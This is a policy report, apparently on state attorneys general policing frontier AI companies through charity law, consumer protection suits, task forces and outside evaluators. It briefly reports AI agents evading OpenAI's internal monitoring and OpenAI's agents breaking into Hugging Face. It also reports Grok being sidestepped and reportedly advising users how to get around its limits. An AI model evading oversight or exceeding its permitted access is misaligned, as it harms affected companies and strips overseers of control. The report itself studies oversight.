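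Contingency fees work best when a case could produce a lot of money. A law firm might invest in a consumer suit with millions of potential violations, but it would have much less reason to spend years seeking an order on how OpenAI isolates its test systems, since the penalties could be small. The state would then have to pay for the part of the case that matters most for safety.

### Pooling staff and the AI task force

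States can also share the work. Atkins and colleagues describe multistate cases against fraudulent charities that no single office could have handled as well. An office with one part-time charity lawyer can join a case that a larger office has built.

States could jointly pay for a team of engineers, who would bring technical skill that more lawyers would not. If the 42 offices that signed the December 2025 letter split the $7 million a year that California estimated for its program, each would pay about $167,000 a year. They would have to agree on who directs the team and which companies it examines first.

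The closest thing to a joint technical effort is a task force that North Carolina's Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, and Utah's Derek Brown, a Republican, announced in November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft joined at the start, and the Attorney General Alliance, an association of these officials, helps run it. The members planned to identify new problems, develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers and create a permanent forum where attorneys general could coordinate their responses, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025). Jackson and Brown expected more states and companies to join, Duffy reported for CNN.

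A year later, the task force does not appear to have published any safeguards. It may have been useful in private, since company engineers can explain their systems to state lawyers who have never worked with such technology. But OpenAI has an interest in what the safeguards require, and by the end of October 2026 ten states were suing it over harm to ChatGPT's users. An attorney general would need independent advice to tell whether a company was describing a real technical limit or avoiding an expensive precaution.

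Washington State's separate AI task force has produced more. The state legislature required three reports, and the task force delivered the last after two years. It made eleven recommendations, and lawmakers introduced bills on eight of those subjects, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The legal deadline probably helped. But the task force studied how people use AI across the state and recommended policies, which is different from testing models.

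### What outside evaluators can see

Some private researchers now have much better access to AI companies than any attorney general is known to have. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluation group METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

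OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR had already shown how much a few specialists can find. Its paper *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. By contrast, Johnson reported that Bonta's office has accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

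Evaluators such as METR depend on the companies' permission. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, but METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. An attorney general can issue a subpoena and ask a judge to enforce it, but may not know which records to demand.

State attorneys general and OpenAI's evaluators could work well together. A settlement or court order could require OpenAI to keep its evaluators, let them choose what to examine and let them give the attorney general their unredacted findings. The state would get specialist knowledge without hiring a full research team, and the evaluators would no longer depend entirely on the company's goodwill. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are much narrower than this arrangement.

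### Could lawyers manage without in-house scientists?

Courts regularly handle technical disputes. Lawyers without medical degrees try cases about surgical devices, and each side brings experts whom the other can cross-examine. A California judge can also appoint an independent expert. On this view, an attorney general needs good trial lawyers and a budget for expert witnesses, and a permanent staff of AI researchers would be a waste of money.

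This is mostly true of lawsuits over past events. In Bonta's case over the Hugging Face attack, the lawyers know roughly what to ask, and a computer security expert can help them interpret the records. But in medical cases, independent doctors have often published studies of the product, an advantage that AI cases usually lack. Much of the best evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that made it, and many of the people qualified to interpret that evidence have worked for AI companies or hope to.

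The argument is much weaker for continuous supervision, because an office has no reason to hire an outside expert until somebody recognizes a problem. Suppose that at a quarterly meeting under the California memorandum, an OpenAI manager mentions that some agents "reached external resources" during a test. A lawyer might take this for a routine detail, while an engineer would ask whether the agents were supposed to have internet access, how they got it and whether anyone had been watching.

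A few technical employees would help a lot. They could prepare questions for the meetings, write more precise subpoenas and choose outside experts, without running large experiments themselves. AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than a state can, so attorneys general would probably have to rely on people who wanted to do public service or take a short break from industry.

### After the November 2026 elections

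Eleven new attorneys general will take office in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026). The law firm counted 29 Democrats and 22 Republicans after the vote. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) confirmed that Democrats took the office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

Three of those five states, Iowa, Kansas and Texas, are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. In Iowa, Brenna Bird lost 51–49 to Nate Willems less than three weeks after filing her suit. In Texas, Nathan Johnson will replace Ken Paxton, who ran for the Senate and lost. The suits belong to the states, so they do not end when the officials leave, but the new attorneys general can change what the suits seek, settle them or drop them.

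They have little political reason to drop them. WilmerHale reports that many of the winners are somewhat skeptical of AI and that nearly all of them campaigned on issues such as consumer protection. Willems was one of those who did. Swain Wood, a partner at the firm, told NPR that he expects more bipartisan coalitions, particularly on economic issues. WilmerHale advises companies on dealing with attorneys general, so it benefits when clients worry about them, but the bipartisan case against Meta supports his prediction.

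A Democrat will now lead the Texas attorney general's office and may choose different allies. James Tierney, a Harvard law professor who has advised more than thirty attorneys general, told NPR that Republicans would miss the "heft" and the number of lawyers that Texas had brought to their cases. A small state that had counted on Texas to do the expensive work in a joint investigation may need another partner.

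Turnover is a particular problem for technical expertise. The states' case against Meta took about three years, so some AI cases will outlast the terms of the attorneys general who filed them. Career staff can carry a case from one attorney general to the next, but an office with a single AI specialist can lose most of its technical knowledge when that person takes another job. SB 69 would have made California's AI program a legal requirement. Without such a law, Bonta's successor could close it.

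## Whether states fill the gap when federal enforcement retreats

State attorneys general share the job of policing AI companies with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 2025, while the White House took a light approach to AI, the states "stepped into the void", according to *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026). The record only partly supports the idea that states substitute for federal enforcers by doing more when Washington does less, because the FTC's retreat was narrow and short, and the states and the FTC have often acted within weeks of each other.

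### The FTC's record on AI

In September 2024, the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. None was a frontier developer, and three of the cases concerned allegedly deceptive business opportunities, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

Another of the five, Rytr, sold an AI writing service that could draft customer reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive shoppers and that offering the tool was unfair in itself. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering AI tools that write reviews or testimonials, and the FTC approved the order in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who dissented, became chair the next month.

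In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to drop the Rytr order, its first step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. Three of the FTC's five seats were empty, and both remaining members were Republicans, Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported.

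The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the original complaint did not identify any false review that someone had published using Rytr's tool. The complaint also did not allege that Rytr knew its customers were breaking the law. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

This reasoning matters for frontier AI because much of the danger comes from what someone might do with a model. A model that could help design a virus also has many legitimate uses, so the FTC would struggle to call it unlawful before anyone misused it. Federal law counts a practice as unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury, but the FTC now wants facts showing that the injury is likely.

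The FTC continued some oversight of AI. In its announcement about Rytr, it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had promoted a chatbot as a robot lawyer. It had also begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

In the summer of 2026, the FTC began investigating whether leading AI companies were putting consumers at risk. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to question top executives, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News. On 26 October the agency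 ordered Anthropic executives to testify, as reported in Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

### State and federal actions side by side

| Period | News | FTC | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to January 2025 | OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company | Operation AI Comply; orders against Rytr and DoNotPay | Delaware and California examine OpenAI's plan |
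| August and September 2025 | Meta's chatbot guidelines; the Raine family's suit | Inquiry into companion chatbots | Letter to 13 companies; California and Delaware warn OpenAI |
| December 2025 | Further reports of harm to chatbot users | Drops the Rytr order | 42 attorneys general send 13 companies a list of demands |
| June 2026 | More private suits against OpenAI | No known new AI case | Florida sues OpenAI; several states subpoena it |
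| July to November 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Letter from 15 states, subpoenas, and ten more suits |

The states and the FTC became more active after the same news in August and September 2025, and again in the autumn of 2026. The FTC sent its October demands on the day eight states sued OpenAI. This suggests that public events explain the timing of state action better than a federal retreat does.

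Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is more consistent with the theory that states step in when federal enforcement retreats. It came about nine months after the FTC began its chatbot inquiry, which had not led to any public case against the company. But the December 2025 letter could not have been a reaction to the FTC's decision to drop the Rytr case, which came 13 days later. No state seems to have taken up that case since.

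The states' most detailed safety agreement also has little to do with a federal retreat. Bonta and Jennings began examining OpenAI's restructuring in 2024, while the FTC was still bringing new AI cases. They used charity law, and states have long been mainly responsible for supervising charities. The FTC Act generally does not cover nonprofits.

Many attorneys general complain about Congress more than about the FTC. Weaver and colleagues note that North Carolina's Jeff Jackson said, "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," when he helped launch the bipartisan AI task force in November 2025. Congress had never passed a safety law for frontier models, so federal officials could not retreat from enforcing one.

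States also work alongside active federal enforcers. In April 2025, 17 attorneys general and the Justice Department won an antitrust case against Google. In October, five attorneys general joined an FTC case against the property websites Zillow and Redfin. The FTC's AI investigation could also help the states, because federal law lets the agency share evidence with state enforcers who agree to keep it confidential. Shared evidence would be especially useful to California, which accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas poorly.

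Even a very active FTC would leave work for the states. Unlike most state attorneys general, it usually cannot seek civil penalties for a company's first unfair or deceptive act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to win refunds for consumers.

### Research on suits against the federal government

The best-known data on state attorneys general come from a database of their lawsuits compiled by Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University. States filed 76 multistate suits against George W. Bush's administration in eight years and 78 against Barack Obama's, according to The Hill's *States sue Trump administration at record pace*. They filed 103 in the first three years of Trump's first term. Bloomberg Government reported that they filed nearly 100 more between January 2025 and May 2026.

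Cronkite News (2025) used the same database to count suits by party.

| President | Suits by attorneys general of the other party | Suits by attorneys general of the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 155 | 4 |
| Biden | 122 | 8 |

Attorneys general from the party that did not hold the presidency filed more than nine in ten of these suits. But the suits challenge federal policies, such as those on immigration and the environment, so they cannot show whether states sue more companies when federal enforcers sue fewer. Nolette treats suits against the federal government and investigations of companies as separate "tracks". He wrote during Trump's first year in office that attorneys general investigating companies usually seek nationwide changes to corporate governance as well as money. The safety terms that Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI fit that description well.

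State attorneys general also draw on the same staff to sue the federal government and to oversee AI companies. If federal policy provokes more suits against the government, a state may have fewer lawyers to oversee AI companies just when federal enforcement is weak.

### What happened when the CFPB stopped work

Consumer finance is a closer comparison because it involves cases against companies. In early 2025, the Trump administration halted much of the work of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau ended investigations, dismissed lawsuits and tried to fire nearly all its staff, according to *2025 State Enforcement Recap* (Caton, 2025).

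New York responded quickly. Attorney General Letitia James sued a national bank over its savings accounts after the CFPB dropped a similar case. She also cited the attack on the bureau as a reason to widen the state's consumer protection law. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the RAISE Act's new office, hired a CFPB veteran to lead its consumer protection and enforcement division.

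Attorneys general of both parties responded by hiring former CFPB employees and expanding their budgets for outside lawyers, News From The States reported. Caton describes four Republican attorneys general who separately sued a carmaker over selling drivers' data. Three of their states, Arkansas, Nebraska and Texas, later sued OpenAI, also under consumer protection law.

It is less clear how much state enforcement grew overall. In August 2025, Today's General Counsel's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Enforcement Gap May Prompt State Action* (2025) relayed a lawyer's view that there had been no significant increase yet, since hiring and investigations take time. Five months later, Watson, Taylor and Arshad (2026), in *State AG Enforcement During CFPB Gap Predicts 2026 Trends*, wrote that attorneys general had regulated consumer finance more in 2025 than ever before. Both could be right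 if cases picked up late in the year. But many of these accounts come from lawyers who advise companies on such cases, and they do not compare the number of cases in each state before and after the cuts, which would be much better evidence.

More state cases would not replace everything the CFPB did. *States Cannot Replace the CFPB* (Rust 2025) argues that states lack the bureau's legal powers and capacity, including its supervision of large national banks. Rust works for a consumer advocacy group that wants to preserve the bureau, but the law does limit what states can do. The federal consumer finance statute lets states enforce many of its provisions, as the law firm Covington explains, but only the CFPB can enforce the statute itself against national banks. States also relied on the bureau for complaint data, joint examinations and training.

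The comparison probably understates how hard it would be for states to replace federal enforcement in frontier AI. James could start from a complaint that federal lawyers had written, and states could hire people who had spent years investigating banks. Attorneys general have no abandoned federal cases about dangerous AI models to take over, and few former officials have worked on such a case.

### Republican attorneys general under a Republican president

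Republican attorneys general filed nine of the ten state suits over harm to ChatGPT users, though Nolette's figures might suggest that Democrats would bring most of the AI cases while Trump was president. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* described a "notable partisan cast" in the October group, where Arizona's Kris Mayes was the only Democrat. California's suit over Hugging Face brings the total to nine Republican suits and two Democratic ones.

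Bonta and Jennings, both Democrats, opened their reviews of OpenAI while Joe Biden was president. Neither party waited for the other to control the White House before acting against an AI company, so these cases do not follow the partisan pattern of suits against the federal government.

One explanation is that a Republican could sue over ChatGPT without opposing Trump. Protecting children is popular in both parties, and in his December 2025 order, Trump told his advisers not to propose displacing state child safety laws. By October 2026, the FTC was also investigating OpenAI and, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so was the House Oversight Committee.

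But some Republicans went well beyond child safety. Arkansas's suit and the August letter about Hugging Face both sought to halt some of OpenAI's model testing, even though the White House opposed state regulation of AI development. Loyalty to the president does not seem to have held these officials back.

The parties still differ over federal regulation: almost no Republicans signed the September letter asking Congress to regulate AI. Mayes signed it, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office, and sued OpenAI three weeks later. Republicans who sued but did not sign may prefer to enforce existing law.

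### What only the federal government can do

In that letter, the states warned of risks to national security and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). State attorneys general have little power over either risk. They can sue a company whose model attacks a hospital, but they cannot order the military or intelligence agencies to find out whether a foreign government was involved.

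States also cannot run classified tests. Testers can't tell whether a model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon unless they know which details are secret and dangerous. Federal weapons laboratories employ people with that knowledge and the necessary clearance. A state could subpoena a company's own test results, but the federal government could try to keep classified parts out of court.

Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security in June 2026 (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order set up a federal review of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trump had canceled an earlier signing because he worried that the text would threaten America's lead over China.

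A state could still make use of voluntary federal testing. In a settlement with California, for example, OpenAI could promise to submit every new frontier model for testing, and a judge could then enforce that promise. The federal government would have to agree to test the models, and the state might never see the results.

States have even less power over export rules. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American companies may sell abroad, which affects how quickly foreign developers can train powerful models. States have little room to set their own foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions.

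An attorney general can investigate a foreign developer that serves people in the state. In February 2025, Texas announced an investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek over data harvesting, according to JD Supra's *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance*. But a state would find it hard to enforce a judgment against a company with no staff or property in the United States, and it cannot negotiate a safety treaty with China.

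### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

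The accord became more specific over the next two months. A White House task force co-chaired by Ferguson adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force also told companies to report and fix safety incidents immediately. On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. The signers are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

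These promises could achieve some things that the states have not. They cover six companies, whereas the California memorandum covers one. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. The task force may also be able to combine the auditors' work with federal testing more easily than a state could.

But the accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, as quoted by Political Wire. It sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Standards that did not yet exist in early December will largely determine how strict its audits are and whether the auditors must be as independent as Illinois requires.

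Ferguson's two roles could help or hurt enforcement. As chair of the FTC, he can investigate a company that breaks a promise it made to his task force, which gives the companies a reason to cooperate. But he may be reluctant to show that an accord the president celebrated has failed. State attorneys general did not negotiate the accord, so they would have less reason to protect its reputation.

Eight states sued OpenAI 15 days after the accord was signed, and California sued about a month later. Most of their claims concern what OpenAI had already done, and the accord's promise of future audits does not compensate families or penalize misleading advertisements. The accord does more to weaken the case for new court orders on testing, because OpenAI can argue that its auditors make such orders unnecessary.

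The accord could also help the states bring new cases. If a company tells the public that independent auditors monitor its models but refuses to let the auditors see its most serious incidents, that statement might well be deceptive under state consumer protection law, even though an attorney general could not sue for a breach of the accord. California similarly argues that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

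## Whether the leverage reaches companies other than OpenAI

California and Delaware had unusual power over OpenAI in 2025 because a charity controlled the company and its restructuring needed their consent. No charity controls Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, so an attorney general who wants safety commitments from them has to rely mostly on laws that apply to any business.

### The companies compared

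| Company | Legal form | Charitable assets | Links to California and Delaware | Main state powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | The Foundation's stake and Class N stock | San Francisco headquarters; Delaware charters | Charity law, the 2025 agreements, consumer protection, nuisance, SB 53 |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects some directors | None known, unless the trust counts as charitable | San Francisco headquarters; Delaware charter and trust | Consumer protection, nuisance, SB 53 |
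| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | A grantmaking foundation that does not control Google | Mountain View headquarters; Delaware charter | Consumer protection, nuisance, SB 53 |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | None that controls Meta | Menlo Park headquarters; long chartered in Delaware | Consumer protection, nuisance, SB 53, and its 2026 settlement with the states |
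| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation | None known | Offices in California; SpaceX moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024 | Consumer protection, nuisance, SB 53, laws on sexual images |
| Developers based abroad | Varies | Usually none under US supervision | Users, but often no staff or property | Consumer protection, and SB 53 for those large enough, but orders are hard to enforce |

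An attorney general could make Google's foundation spend its money properly, but that would give the state no say over Google's models, because Google owns the foundation and does not answer to it. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is a nonprofit that builds models, so charity law covers it, but it is not a frontier developer.

Consumer protection law depends on where customers live, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its charter. If a foreign developer is out of reach, an attorney general could sue an American company that sells access to the developer's model.

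### Why a public benefit corporation is not a charity

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation "intended to produce a public benefit". Shareholders own it and can take its profits, although the name can suggest that the public has a legal claim on it. A charity, by contrast, has no owners and must use its assets for its purpose. The same law bars nonprofits from merging with PBCs, which blocks one easy way of turning charitable assets into private ones.

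A PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. But under section 365, the directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit. If a PBC released a dangerous model, its victims could sue over their injuries but could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission.

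Under section 367, only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had in June 2026, 2% would cost about $17 billion. After a public offering, a small advocacy group could afford to sue. It would have to buy shares early, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the company made the disputed decision.

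Winning a suit would be harder than qualifying to bring one. The law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this protection in August 2026 in its first decision on PBCs (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). PBC directors who sell control of the company do not have the usual duty to get shareholders the best price (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC*, 2026). The ruling helps directors who put safety ahead of money, but it would also help directors who put money first after careful discussion.

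Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations (PBCs) gives attorneys general no role in enforcing a company's mission. Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own shares, even in "any other type of action", so a state that owns none apparently cannot sue under it. However, some attorneys general represent public pension funds in court, and a fund with $2 million of shares in a listed PBC could qualify as a plaintiff.

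Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers. A judge would be very reluctant to revoke a large company's charter over a disputed safety decision. A deception claim is more realistic. If a PBC told customers that it put safety first and its records showed otherwise, a state could sue over the false statement without enforcing the balancing duty.

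### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created an independent trust with five trustees, who elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that one trustee is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

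Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares (Class T). These originally let it elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions. The arrangement resembles OpenAI's Class N stock, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and has a committee that can halt a release.

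AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not published the details. If a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the trustees' powers, the trustees may hesitate to use them against the stockholders' wishes.

It is unclear whether any attorney general has authority over the trust. It is a Delaware "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Attorneys general supervise charitable purpose trusts, but Delaware also allows noncharitable ones, which private parties enforce.

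Jennings could argue that a trust meant to help AI benefit humanity is charitable, because courts have long counted benefits to the whole community as a charitable purpose. Anthropic could answer that the trust's job is to choose directors for a for-profit company. Stockholders also seem able to abolish the trust, which suggests that its founders did not mean to create a charity, since charitable trusts are normally hard to change without a court. Anthropic probably has the better argument. No attorney general seems to have claimed authority over the trust, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

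Even if Jennings won, she would supervise how the trustees choose directors, not how Anthropic tests its models. She could act if the trustees ignored the trust's purpose or took bribes, but she would gain nothing like the meetings, notices and safety powers in the 2025 agreements.

### State action on Grok

The states' dispute with xAI is the best test of what they can do without charity law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that in December 2025 xAI gave all users of its Grok chatbot tools to create and edit images. People used the tools to turn ordinary photographs into fake sexual images, which they posted on X, the social network under the same ownership.

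Estimates of the number of images differ. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) cites a *New York Times* count of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41% of them sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated about 3 million sexualized images in eight days, including 23,000 of children, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

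California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI over Grok's sexual images on 14 January 2026 and called Grok's role "shocking" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). X announced new restrictions within hours, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. Malaysia and Indonesia had already announced temporary bans on Grok, and other governments were investigating. Bonta may have affected when X announced the restrictions, but X was probably working on them before he acted, since it is unlikely to have designed them in a few hours.

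X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. Only subscribers could use the account to create or edit images. X also promised to block such edits wherever they are illegal, DW reported. The general ban did not apply to the separate Grok app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, and TechSpot (2026) relayed reports that users could easily get around the ban.

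Two days later Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter. In *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office noted that creating and distributing child sexual abuse material is a crime, and argued that xAI's practices also broke California's civil laws. These laws gave Bonta a much clearer legal basis than the attorneys general had in their general letters to chatbot companies. Arizona opened its own investigation (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*).

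On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. They asked how it would:

- make Grok unable to produce sexual images of people without their consent
- remove the images that already existed
- act against the users who had made them
- let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content

The attorneys general who signed the letter to xAI conceded that other AI tools had similar problems, but thought Grok deserved special attention because xAI had made sexualized images so easy to create and publish, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also acknowledged that xAI's recent measures seemed to have reduced the number of these images. Delaware signed the letter, but California, which was already pursuing its own case, did not.

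By mid-February SpaceX had bought xAI. The purchase did not give Bonta the kind of power he had over OpenAI's restructuring, because no charity's assets were involved. He told Reuters that his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and that xAI would have to answer for its past conduct even if it had. He said xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers make some sexualized content. His investigation does not seem to have led to a lawsuit by early December.

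Baltimore did sue, filing a complaint in March under its own consumer protection ordinance. Virginia warned the companies of legal action in October, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX, X and xAI, which SpaceX had renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Oregon and Virginia both rely on consumer protection law. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and sold a "spicy mode" to attract users, while claiming "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Oregon likewise accuses them of promoting unsafe products as safe (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). The suits allege that Grok can still make sexual images of people without their consent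 and advises users on how to get around its limits. The company replied that such content has no place on X or in Grok, and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

The companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what users post. That defense is weaker here because Grok itself generated the images and the states are suing partly over the companies' own statements. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation.

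xAI restricted Grok within three weeks of the first wave of images, but ten months after the multistate letter, two of its signers were alleging that the problem continued. The states still showed that they could act against a developer with no charitable assets. However, they could see this harm on a public website, and they would not be able to see a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

### Scrutiny of Anthropic

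On 30 September 2026, Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) connected the remark to the companies' own safety warnings. Bonta called the work "a top priority for our office" and "all hands on deck".

His public actions since then have concerned only OpenAI. He announced a subpoena to the company the same day and sued it in November, but no similar step against Anthropic had become public by early December. Investigations are often confidential, so he may have sent Anthropic questions privately. The FTC has also sent Anthropic questions.

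OpenAI was an easier target because its agents had attacked another company for days. The reported incidents involving Anthropic's models were much smaller. Bonta could still compare Anthropic's public safety promises with its records, as he is doing with OpenAI. SB 53 would also let him penalize Anthropic for breaking its own safety framework. He would need evidence of a violation for either claim, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had to satisfy him before it could restructure.

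### Open-weight models

All these powers depend on a company being able to change its product. When X restricted Grok, the new rules applied to everyone using the account. But a developer that releases an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run. Users can then remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both released models this way.

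A judge can order an open-weight model's developer to stop distributing the weights, but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. An attorney general could sue people who misuse the model or companies that build products on it, though a criminal running it at home would be hard to find. The developer's license may forbid harmful uses, but the developer has little ability to detect them, and the state is not a party to the license.

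State courts treat this loss of control differently in nuisance cases. When Rhode Island's supreme court rejected the lead paint case in 2008, it held that a defendant must control the thing causing the nuisance when it does the damage. A developer that had given its weights away could use that rule to defeat a claim. In California, Bonta could rely on *People v. ConAgra* to argue that a developer is liable for knowingly promoting a dangerous model, even though others ran it.

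The best time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights, while it still has the only copy, but SB 53 does not let the state stop a release. A request for a court order forbidding publication would also face a free speech argument. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but the law is unsettled on whether weights, which people cannot read as they read code, deserve the same protection.

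### Other deals, and the limits of the OpenAI method

Companies that are not charities also make deals that attorneys general can oppose. On 24 November 2026, 42 attorneys general objected to Character.AI's plan to auction its platform and users' private chats a week later. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The attorneys general said the sale had no safeguards for these customers. Any conditions they won would most naturally limit what a buyer could do with the chats, not how it tested its models.

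Mergers can also give states leverage. The Supreme Court confirmed in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that a state can ask a federal court to undo an anticompetitive merger. But the state has to show harm to competition, and a judge would have no obvious reason to order safety tests as the remedy, though a company eager to close a deal might offer to run them.

States have less direct power over a share offering because it generally does not need an attorney general's consent. Under the state's Martin Act, New York's attorney general can sue over misleading statements to investors without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. That could reach any AI company selling shares in New York. Such a case would be difficult if it concerned future risks. New York lost one against ExxonMobil in 2019 over what the company had told investors about the costs of climate regulation.

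Attorneys general could ask other developers for many of the terms OpenAI accepted, including a committee with power over releases and regular meetings with the state. Meta's settlement, which brought Virginia $353 million, shows that a company doesn't have to be a charity to accept binding safety measures. But the states first had to sue Meta over harm to children and take the case to trial, whereas they could bargain with OpenAI before a model had caused a catastrophe.

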